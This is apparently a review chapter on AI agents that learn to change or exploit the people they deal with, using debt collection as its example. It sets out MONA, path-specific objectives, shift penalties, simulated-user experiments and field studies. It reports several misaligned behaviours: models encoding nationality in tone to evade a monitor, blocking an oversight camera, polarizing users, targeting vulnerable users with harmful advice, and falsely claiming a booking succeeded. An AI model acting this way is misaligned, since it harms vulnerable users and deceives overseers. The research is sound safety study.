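Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, get the foresight from an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future rewards. MONA favors the action that maximizes

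r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much that action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. It can be a person, a model of people's ratings or another AI system, and it scores actions during training, so nobody has to approve every live message.

Suppose the agent grants Dana forbearance in March. It collects nothing that month, but a loan officer who knows that Dana's employer cut her hours gives the action a high score. A trick that would bring results in October through some obscure change in Dana doesn't raise the March score unless the officer can see why it would help. In causal-diagram terms, the agent choosing its March message has no instrumental control incentive on anything in later steps. It does have one on the officer's approval,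 so it has a reason to make its actions look good to the officer.

In one of the paper's three experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote an invented loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

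Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor almost never caught it. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. Under MONA, with the same rewards and monitor, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the swap made almost no difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still hid them, so the usual penalty for mentioning nationality probably did not cause the hiding.

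The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rater's score with the outcome of letting a frozen copy of the model finish each case, and the coded summaries returned. A lender would find it hard to keep approval independent of results, because it has years of payment records and the obvious way to build an approval score is to fit it to them.

A theorem in the same paper shows that if approval equals an exact forecast of future reward under the best possible policy, MONA produces a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. In Dana's case, a perfect forecaster of dollars would rate the friendly check-ins highest, since they collect the most over the year, and MONA would again produce the habit-forming policy. MONA helps Dana only to the extent that the overseer withholds approval for building habits, and the overseer works for the lender.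 MONA is meant to prevent strategies that overseers can't understand, but a collections manager understands friendly check-ins and may like them. A debt adviser who answers to borrowers would be a better approver, though a lender has little commercial reason to appoint one.

The MONA paper acknowledges that the method also does nothing about harm that takes a single step. If an agent invents a deadline to bring in a payment the same afternoon, that is one action with an immediate reward. The paper advises making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. In Dana's case, this probably means scoring individual messages instead of whole weeks of contact.

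The method also reduces performance, because the agent can't learn good strategies that no overseer foresees. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to find them. That exception arguably covers developers whose agents deal with people in arrears for a year.

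Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with approval from simple trained classifiers, which is more realistic than the ideal approval used originally. In this small grid world, an agent can score twice by blocking the camera that watches it. In the original results, ordinary training produced this cheat in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with ideal approval never produced it and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. The best version with learned approval also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Its training was hundreds of times shorter than the original, so the agent may have learned too little to do anything, including cheat. The experiment doesn't show whether learned approval is safe, but it suggests that a usable approver is harder to build than the rest of the method.

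### Leaving out gains that run through the person

Instead of cutting off the future, a designer can count all of it except the part that comes from changing Dana. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy for a motivated agent to misuse. People's preferences are their main example. A path-specific objective scores an action a by

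U(a, Z_ā),

the total reward the agent would get if it took a while the delicate state Z developed as it would have under a default action ā. Every effect of the action counts except those that pass through Z.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and computes rewards as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

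In the case of the borrower who becomes compliant under pressure, the objective would treat her payment habits as delicate and honest dealing as the default. A year of pressure would then score only 720 dollars, the amount it would collect if she had not become compliant. Honest dealing would score 1,200 dollars, so the agent would choose it. The lender would give up the extra 180 dollars that pressure would actually have collected, but an operator can at least see this cost.

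In the ice-cream example, if the person falls into the river by accident, the same agent takes the short path, because it may use a change it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it could hurt Dana. Suppose she becomes compliant after a frightening letter from another creditor. An agent trained this way would still have a strong incentive to press her, even though it had none to make her compliant.

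Removing the incentive also does not prevent side effects. The method is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15% longer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are exposed to many competing influences. Dana's habits around the debt have less of that protection, because nearly every message about it comes from one agent.

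Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't identify these effects. A lender can randomly assign borrowers to different messages and compare their payments, but it can't send Dana a message that changes her balance while leaving her habits as they would have been without the message. Calculating the effects therefore requires a simulator or strong assumptions.

Someone also has to decide which things about Dana count as delicate. A reminder works only by changing what she believes or notices, so if all her beliefs count as delicate, the agent gets no credit for telling her that a hardship plan exists. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' tastes in their recommender but let the system build loyalty, reasoning that good service may fairly earn it. But for a borrower who can't leave, loyalty might mean paying this lender before the electricity company, which is the habit in dispute.

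### Charging the agent for the shifts it causes

A designer who can predict how a policy will change people can penalize the policy for that change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) start from records of what a recommender showed users and what they chose. They train a model to estimate each user's preferences so that the estimates predict the user's next choice. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. They then use the model to simulate users' interactions with a recommender that has not been deployed. At each step, they draw a list of items from the new recommender, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and update the estimate. Repeating these steps forecasts how the new recommender would change users' preferences.

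The next step is to compare the forecast with changes that seem safe. The paper uses two baselines, both of which it calls crude or approximate. One keeps preferences where they started, and the other approximates natural change by letting them evolve as they would if the user saw random items. The penalized recommender's reward is the sum of three engagement scores. These rate the items a user chose by the preferences the user has developed, the initial preferences and the natural ones, so items that please only the changed user score poorly.

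Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so more profitable, when their preferences shifted in certain directions.

| Recommender | Scored by developed preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| One step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
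| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting people's tastes until they enjoyed items that their original preferences rated slightly below zero. With the penalty, it did best on both baselines but lost about 30% of its engagement. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. Long-horizon planning did more damage than short-horizon planning without the penalty. With the penalty it did less, presumably because an agent has to look ahead to avoid changing people.

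These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which no company can observe in real people. When the learned model estimated the scores instead, it ranked the penalized and unpenalized recommenders correctly but scored the unpenalized one too high. It gave an unpenalized recommender trained on simulated choices a total of 7.17, when the true total was 3.36, while its estimate for the penalized counterpart was nearly right. A lender could use such a model to compare two policies, but would be unwise to approve a policy just because its score exceeded a fixed threshold.

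Debt makes it harder to infer what a person wants and to choose a baseline. Clicking is free, so a click is reasonable evidence of what someone likes, whereas a payment also depends on whether Dana has money that day. No baseline is obviously safe either. Many borrowers in arrears stop opening letters if no one intervenes, so a penalty for changing what Dana would otherwise do would penalize the agent for getting her to look at her balance.

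Proposals from 2026 try to measure more than distance from a baseline. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends using long-term measures of users, such as a loss of cognitive skills, as constraints or feedback for training language models, with guardrails that take effect when a measure crosses a threshold. The reward for Dana's assistant would then account for her dependence. But if the system infers her independence from her writing, the assistant could raise its score by changing how she writes without making her more independent.

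Kanwal and Tran would allow the agent to change people within limits. One limit, reflective endorsement, rules out a policy if the person, looking back with their final preferences, would clearly have preferred a readily available alternative. On its own, this limit would allow the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because Bob is delighted once he has been influenced. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other constraints, including limits on manipulation and on conflict between a person's wants and values. The limit on manipulation would have to be the main safeguard in a case like Bob's.

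### Hard limits on actions

A rule that the agent may contact Dana at most twice a week and offer only plans from a fixed list is easier to inspect than any of these methods. It requires no theory of her preferences, applies however the developer trained the agent, and lets an outsider check a log to see whether the agent complied. US law already limits how often debt collectors may call. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues give similar examples from other fields, such as keeping an agent that manages a data center within a safe operating range. They consider such limits sensible when people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach the same result.

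Limiting what an agent can say or offer still leaves it many ways to influence the person. If it may send two messages a week, choosing from ten approved texts and sixty permitted hours, it has 600 options for each message, including a true warning at seven on payday morning. If it must choose payment plans from a fixed menu, it cannot invent one with a deceptively low first installment, but it can still hold back the best plan for a week. These limits leave the incentive as strong as before, so the agent will look for gains in whatever the rules still allow.

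Stricter rules can close these gaps. The lender could require the agent to show Dana every plan she qualifies for in its first message, write to her at an hour she has picked, and waive fees by a published test that ignores how often she complains or how fast she answers. The last rule would stop the agent from using waivers to train her. But each rule also removes something useful. For example, the agent could no longer try a different hour when Dana stops reading its messages. With enough rules, the agent would have little left to learn, and a simple program might serve the lender just as well. That may be reasonable for decisions about hardship.

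### Eight ways to score a person who changes

All of these remedies leave open what a well-meaning designer should want the agent to maximize. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidate objectives using the Dynamic Reward MDP, their model of a person whose judgments can change.

| Objective | What scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences held at that step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
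| Final reward | Preferences held at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Preferences held at the start | Locks people in, or pushes them toward a life they will hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Preferences they would have had without the agent | No credit for improving on the natural course, and some unwanted influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, if the policy leaves their natural course unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
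| Myopic reward | Current preferences, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and weakens the agent |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer judges correct | Somebody must choose it, and the agent may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All preferences the person could come to have | A single objection can block everything |

Final reward is the most permissive. Even if Bob's system makes only one choice, it manipulates him. Showing him conspiracy theories scores 100, because he approves of them afterward, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a response after reading it. Flattery scores well if it has won the rater over by then.

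Natural shifts reward handles Bob correctly, since he would never have wanted the material without the system. It fails with Derek, who would have kept dreaming of poetry if left alone. An agent scored by that ambition pushes him into a life he will hate. Privileged reward fails the same way if the designer takes Derek's ambition as the correct preference.

ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. From the policies that pass, it chooses one that no other policy beats by some of those preferences without doing worse by others. Natural Bob loses 110 points each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, so only inaction passes. The rule also stops Diana's AI trainer from nudging her to exercise, because when she is tired she prefers not to be nudged. Kanwal and Tran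 object that inaction always passes, so the rule would probably recommend it in many real cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule is conservative, but add that if nothing an agent could do is unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it.

ParetoUD permits more actions for a borrower like Dana than for Bob. Almost any version of Dana would rather owe less, so an unconditional fee waiver or a lower interest rate could pass. Telling her the true balance could also pass if no version of her would rather not know it. Reminders might fail, because she could come to dread them. The rule would therefore permit many concessions but little persuasion. A lender won't adopt it as its whole objective, but could use it to decide which actions need closer review.

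The eight objectives fail for related reasons. If the changed person's judgment counts, the agent can gain by making the person easier to satisfy. If it doesn't, the agent may hold people to wishes they have outgrown. Requiring all versions of a person to agree avoids both problems, but people who change usually disagree with their former selves about something. Better data on preferences wouldn't settle this, since the paper already assumes the designer knows exactly what those preferences are and how they change.

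Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. People generally manage to help one another acceptably without a unified theory of how to assist someone whose preferences change, and they live with similar impossibility results about combining different people's preferences. AI assistants might reach similar trade-offs. This is a good argument against requiring designers to solve the philosophical problem first. The comparison with human helpers fits Dana's own assistant better than the lender's agent, because a friend who talks her into keeping a budget usually wants her to do well and earns nothing from her compliance. Carroll and colleagues also warn that economic pressures will often set real systems against their users' well-being. Where human helpers do profit from the people they advise, as brokers and some doctors do, societies seldom rely on good judgment alone and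 also impose duties and prohibitions. That is a reason to start the lender's agent with strict limits on its actions and an approver who answers to borrowers, even while the right objective remains unsettled.

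## Experiments that train agents on simulated users

An agent with an incentive to change its user may never learn how. Researchers can test whether it learns by training it on simulated users, which puts no real person at risk. But they also decide how those users react, so it matters which reactions they built in and which strategies the agent had to discover during training.

### Recommenders that change their audience

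A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second case, in which a system's own behavior changes the inputs it receives. Many systems have an incentive to cause such changes but don't act on it, often because their training rewards only the current step. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive and tested whether a different training method could reveal it.

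The researchers' simplest test for agents is a game of repeated choices between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. An agent trained only on its current reward should therefore defect, and under ordinary training the agents nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which regularly replaced the worst 20% of the agents with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its current reward. Agents that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when the worst were replaced, so selection favored cooperation.

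Even without selection, an agent set to ignore future rewards doesn't always do so. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with no weight on later rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated a moment earlier too, so the algorithm credited the present action with a reward that the previous one had earned. So an operator who shortens an agent's horizon still has to check that the agent behaves shortsightedly.

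The same researchers also simulated a news service. They built the simulation so that showing an article makes the type of user who sees it more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Some change in the audience was therefore certain. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level it caused less, so a test on weak systems would have missed the problem.

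Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news service. A lender could similarly pass Dana's account to a different version of the agent every week, but the news service result is a reason not to rely on that.

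Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender that takes future clicks into account. It shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. The "strong left" user, one of five simulated users, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers added this rule because studies of social media had found that exposure to opposing views can polarize people.

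The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom it could not polarize, it recommended what the user already liked. That contrast is the best evidence that it chose the unpopular articles for their effect on users. The same phases appeared with partisan users it had not encountered in training.

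The strategy works because a strong-left user who never changed would click on at most 12 of 30 articles on average. If the early right-wing articles brought that user to the ceiling by the halfway point, the user would click on about 11 articles in the second half alone. But a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending articles at random for the first third of the session, then keeping to the source with the best results so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that safer policies can do nearly as well. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the alternative also polarizes users by accident when it shows them ten random articles, about three of which come from the opposing side. A recommender that did not change its users might have earned noticeably less.

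Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy given enough training, so their result shows that polarizing users was the best policy in their small simulation. It is weaker evidence that the less predictable methods used to train large systems would find that policy.

### Language models that single out vulnerable users

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, so these ratings are a tempting reward for training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what language models learn from them. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated its replies as the user would, and training made highly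 rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk with someone tempted by, say, drugs or theft | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
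| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Questions about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations before training, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. Models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters, also produced harmful replies. The booking case is the closest to debt collection because the user can't see whether the tool worked, just as Dana can't see which plans her lender's rules allow.

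At first every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. This is implausible for the therapy conversations, since many people would rather hear sound advice, so Williams and colleagues made most of those users reward sound advice and only a vulnerable minority reward encouragement of harmful behavior. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to advise everyone else properly. It gave opposite advice in two conversations whose openings differed only in the description of the user's character. The vulnerable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers stopped telling the model this.

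A simplified calculation shows why so small a group is enough. Count a thumbs-up as one point and a thumbs-down as zero. Per hundred users, the model earns 98 points if it gives everyone sound advice, 2 if it gives everyone encouragement, and 100 if it gives each group what that group rewards. The two-point gain over sound advice is small, but nothing offsets it as long as the model can tell the groups apart.

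If the model is unsure whether a user is vulnerable, encouragement raises its expected reward only when the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, reaching that point takes evidence at least 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. A written description of someone's character can provide that much evidence at once, but a single text from Dana probably can't. She might, however, apologize for every delay, reply at two in the morning and accept the first plan offered. Six independent clues, each twice as common among vulnerable borrowers, would together be 64 times as common. Real clues overlap, so the agent would need more than six, but a year of contact could provide them.

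Targeting also makes the harm hard to notice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues found that the effects of the training often barely showed up on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, even when all users were vulnerable. When only 2% were vulnerable, the model trained on therapy conversations scored the same as the original model.

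### What safety training and filtering changed

The researchers tried two remedies. The first mixed examples from ordinary safety training into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer even though it still gave vulnerable users bad advice.

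The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a detailed list of principles and one that trained the model against the conversations the filter removed. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often missed this because a remark about the weather looks harmless. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to encourage harm by training on the borderline cases that remained.

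A lender that filters its agent's messages could run into the same problem. The filter would probably catch a false deadline, which is easy to recognize, but it would let through a true warning sent at seven on payday. Training would then favor the warning because the filter had removed the false deadline.

Williams and colleagues let a model trained on simulated users, 10% of whom were vulnerable, write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes endorsed deceiving users for their own benefit. The training had never rewarded written reasoning, so these justifications were a by-product. The researchers warn that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its reply. Whether or not it does, a monitor that checks the reasoning for openly harmful motives would find few.

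These results apply only partly to an agent that manages a long relationship. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and most of the learned tactics exploited how users rate replies without lastingly changing what users want. In exploratory runs, the researchers also trained the model over as many as ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase significantly over the short conversations. The researchers plausibly attribute this to their training method, so it is still unclear whether longer horizons make such models more manipulative.

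### Negotiating a debt in one conversation

*Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the conflict between a creditor's interests and a borrower's. One language model plays the collector and another plays the borrower, whose finances the collector can't see. They bargain over the discount, the share of the debt due at once, the deadline for that payment and the number of monthly installments. Afterward, a formula projects the borrower's savings and remaining debt over two years. One index then scores how much the creditor recovers and how fast, and another scores the borrower's financial health.

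The researchers compared the models with two finance professionals on synthetic borrowers modeled on real debt records. The professionals recovered 98.5% of the debt on average and the first quarter of it in 17 days. The models recovered 87–96% and took 21–51 days to recover the first quarter. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models concede too much. Yet most of the models left borrowers in worse financial health than the professionals did. GPT-4o scored 0.580 on borrower health, against 0.736 for the professionals, so its concessions evidently didn't go to the borrowers who needed them. Two people are a weak basis for a human standard, however.

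To make the collector firmer, the researchers added one model to plan the negotiation and another to judge each offer. With a small model as the collector, the creditor's index rose from 0.731 to 0.828 while the borrower's fell from 0.793 to 0.525. The researchers count this as an improvement because their combined index, a weighted harmonic mean of the two, rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The published figures fit weights of nine to one in the creditor's favor. The figures in the main comparison of models fit weights of four to one, which would leave the small model's combined index unchanged at about 0.74. With equal weights, it would fall from 0.761 to 0.643. A larger model did better, raising the creditor's index by 0.107 and lowering the borrower's by 0.065.

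Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone is unique*, built a more varied set of borrowers for a benchmark called DebtBench. Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, worked on both this study and the previous one. DebtBench contains 11,000 personas, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. To create them, the team fitted a statistical model to real debt records, generated artificial profiles from it and matched each real borrower to the most similar profile. A language model then used real collection conversations to add a personality, a way of speaking, a level of legal and financial knowledge, and a life story such as a lost job or a family illness.

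Finally, a language model played each persona in a trial conversation, and another check compared its behavior with the persona's description. When the two conflicted, the procedure changed the description to match the behavior. If the model played a defensive borrower as calm, the description could therefore change to a calm borrower, which shifts the collection toward people that language models can already imitate. Twenty raters with financial experience gave a sample of conversations about 4 out of 5 for realism and consistency, though agreement among the raters was only fair to moderate.

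Yang and colleagues used these personas to train a collector called DebtGPT. At each turn it drafts several replies, and a language model selects the best for respect, transparency and feasibility. The program then plays out the rest of the conversation from each selected reply and scores the whole of it:

R = w₁ × (value of the agreement to the creditor) + w₂ × (satisfaction score)

The weights w₁ and w₂ balance the two parts. A language model scores satisfaction by judging the conversation from the borrower's side. Training then makes replies that led to higher totals more likely.

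This gives DebtGPT some foresight. When the researchers removed the played-out conversations from training, its collection rate fell from 79.5% to 65.4%, because it made larger concessions to be liked. But the foresight ends when the borrower accepts a plan, which may run for 24 months. The reward doesn't depend on whether the borrower keeps to the plan, and the collection rate counts what borrowers agree to pay, with failed negotiations counted as zero. The researchers measure whether borrowers can afford their plans but leave affordability out of the reward. Affordability hardly changed with training, so there is no sign here that DebtGPT achieved its results with harsher plans overall.

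They compared DebtGPT with 15 other models and, like the earlier study, concluded that most conceded too much. Discounts explain little of this. Dividing the collection rate by the share of successful negotiations gives the average share of the debt recovered in an agreement, which implies an average discount of 5.2% for the model DebtGPT was trained from and 5.4% for DebtGPT, although the rules allowed up to 30%. DebtGPT's collection rate was higher because it reached agreement in 84.1% of conversations, compared with 73.2% for the original model. If the models were too generous, it was probably in the size of the first payment and the length of the plan.

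"Too much" also means too much for the creditor. In one example, an unemployed borrower called Leo, who owes 2,400 dollars as Dana does, negotiates with both versions. Under the untrained version's final terms, he would pay 288 dollars within two weeks and then 136 a month for a year, before interest. Under DebtGPT's terms, he would pay 480 dollars and then 160 a month. Yang and colleagues describe the second agreement as better, which is true for the creditor if Leo can pay.

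A satisfaction score doesn't necessarily protect the borrowers who most need it. The results for GPT-4o as the collector show this best.

| Type of borrower | Reached an agreement | Income covers the installments | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 79.5% | 97.4% | 5.9 |
| Avoidant | 91.6% | 95.2% | 7.5 |
| Helpless | 98.0% | 89.8% | 7.9 |
| Cooperative | 98.3% | 100% | 8.1 |

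The helpless borrowers agreed almost every time and were very satisfied, but their plans were the least affordable. That isn't evidence that GPT-4o exploited them, because they may have had less money. Still, the table shows that an agent rewarded for agreements and satisfaction would score well with the people most likely to accept plans they can't keep. An agent that had known Dana for months would be in a good position to recognize that she is one of them.

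Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, including GPT-4o, so the rankings are weak evidence about the collectors lenders could deploy now.

### Planning six months ahead

Prado, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, simulate collection over months instead of one conversation. Each borrower has a hidden state made up of six numbers. In the version used for the main results, it changes every month by the rule

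zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + b w(cₜ),

where zₜ is the state in month t. The fixed matrix A makes the effects of earlier contacts fade, and b is the fixed direction in which a contact moves the borrower. The strength w(cₜ) is 0 for no contact, 0.4 for a text or WhatsApp message and 1 for a phone call. A call in March therefore still has some effect in June. The chance that the borrower pays depends on this state, the discount, the state of the account and how tired the borrower is of being contacted. The agent sees only two noisy measurements of the hidden state.

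The agent takes over each loan with six months of records and six months left. Every month it picks one of four contact options and one of 21 discounts. Its score is the expected cash from the first payment minus contact costs, as a percentage of what a planner with full knowledge of the borrower would collect.

| Agent | Plans one month ahead | Plans six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Uses six months of history | 67.78 | 84.40 |
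| Uses only the current month | 65.59 | 80.65 |

Planning further ahead added 15 to 17 points, while the history added 2 to 4. Such a difference would give an operator a strong commercial reason to choose the longer horizon. But a real lender can't assume it would gain as much, because Prado and colleagues only accepted an environment in which the best six-month plan beat the best month-by-month plan by at least 15 points.

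The gain also should not be read as a reward for changing borrowers, because the agents cannot plan to change them. The agents, which are not language models, combine a statistical forecast of repayment with a search through possible plans, and they hold their measurements of the hidden state fixed during that search. They can predict that repeated contact will tire the borrower, but not that a call will change the hidden state, even though calls do change it. More of the gain may come from spacing out calls and timing discounts, which could suit borrowers too, but Prado and colleagues did not separate these effects.

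The score also stops at the first payment, so the agent would gain nothing further if the borrower got into the habit of paying this lender before anyone else. The score does not measure the borrower's welfare.

### What simulated users can and cannot establish

Simulations are best suited to refuting the claim that training would never find a harmful strategy. Williams and colleagues refuted it for models that had already had safety training, with a reward that a company might really use. Nobody told the model to target anyone. The finding holds as long as a few real people would reward bad advice in a similar way, even if the average simulated user is unrealistic.

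It gives no estimate of how many such people there are. The researchers chose the 2% figure and the rule that opposing articles polarize partisan users. For a lender with 100,000 accounts, 2% would be 2,000 borrowers and 0.02% would be 20. Training might produce the same strategy in both cases, but the harm would be a hundred times greater at 2%.

The agent may also learn what works on the simulator instead of what works on people. A language model playing a borrower can accept a plan because acceptance is a natural way to end the conversation, and it never has to pay the installments. Raters can judge whether its words sound real, but not whether a real borrower would have agreed after the same message. The simulation could overstate or understate how often real borrowers would agree, since they may be more suspicious than the simulated one but also more frightened.

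Finding no manipulation in a simulation is weaker evidence than finding it. If the simulated users can't change, the agent can't discover ways to change them, and a weak training method may miss manipulation that a better one would find. None of these experiments trained a language model through months of contact with a user whose habits could change, which is Dana's situation. Researchers could build that simulation now, but they would need records of how real borrowers responded to messages to set its most important parameter, how much a message influences a borrower.

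## Field experiments on chasing and renegotiating debts

Some tax offices and lenders have let software decide how to treat real debtors, and a few have compared the results with those of human staff. Unlike simulations, these studies can measure how much contacting debtors changes what they pay. None tested a language model that dealt with one borrower for months, and few measured anything other than repayment.

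### A tax office that planned ahead

New York State's tax department collects more than a billion dollars in overdue taxes a year. Its call center used to take nearly every debtor through the same steps. Staff phoned first. If that failed, they filed a warrant, which gives the state a legal claim on the debtor's property, and then issued a levy, which orders a third party such as a bank to hand over money. In December 2009 the department switched to a system that chooses the steps for each taxpayer separately. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes the system, which the department built with IBM.

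The system treats collection as a Markov decision process. The state consists of about 200 facts about the taxpayer, such as the balance, past bankruptcies and the number of payments since the department last acted. The eleven possible actions include a letter, a phone call, a warrant, a levy, a field visit and doing nothing. The reward is the money collected. General Electric had managed overdue consumer credit with a similar model by 1992, but its model used a fixed set of states. New York's algorithm finds its own groups of similar taxpayers in the records and values each action by a simple rule:

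long-term value of an action = money it brings in now + long-term value of the best permitted action in the next state

The second term is essential because state law doesn't let the department levy before it has filed a warrant. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011) point out in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can value a warrant fairly without counting the levies that may follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warrant brings in nothing by itself and a later levy brings in $500 six times out of ten. On its first pass through the records, the algorithm counts only immediate money, so it values the warrant at nothing and the levy at $300. On its second pass, it adds the value of the next state, so the warrant is worth $300 too. With each further pass, the algorithm takes one more future step into account.

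The method is "constrained" because the plan for one taxpayer must fit with the plans for all the others. After each pass, the algorithm divides the actions among taxpayers to maximize total collections within the available staff hours, and uses that division in the next pass. It must also follow about 300 legal and business rules, one of which forbids letters to anyone with an active promise to pay within 30 days. Each week the system carried out more than 30,000 automated actions and sent over 8,000 pieces of work to staff.

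Collections rose by 83 million dollars, or 8%, from 2009 to 2010. The department also filed 9% fewer warrants and served 3% fewer levies, so by Abe and colleagues' count 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these measures. But comparing one year with the next can't separate the system's effect from other changes. Collections usually grew by 2–4% a year, which would account for 20 to 40 million dollars of the increase. The economy was also beginning to recover, and in 2009 the state had started to make banks match their customers against its list of debtors, which uncovered many new accounts to levy.

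Miller and colleagues reply that conditions in 2010 should have held collections back. The first round of bank matching had made 2009 an unusually good year, and the call center was short of staff for much of 2010. The department had forecast growth of only 3%, nearly all of it from the new system. Their best evidence is that the money collected per warrant rose by 22%. Not filing the least useful 9% of warrants would have raised that average by only 10%, even if those warrants had brought in nothing. Either the system chose better targets and timing, or warrants became more productive for some outside reason. The department could have found out which by leaving a random group of taxpayers under the old procedure for a year.

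Unlike Dana's agent, New York's system doesn't write the messages or negotiate, so it has fewer ways to influence people. Still, if a levy frightened a taxpayer into paying the rest of the debt sooner, the algorithm would count the extra money in favor of levies. Totals of dollars and warrants can't show whether that happened.

### Whom to call and when to be harsh

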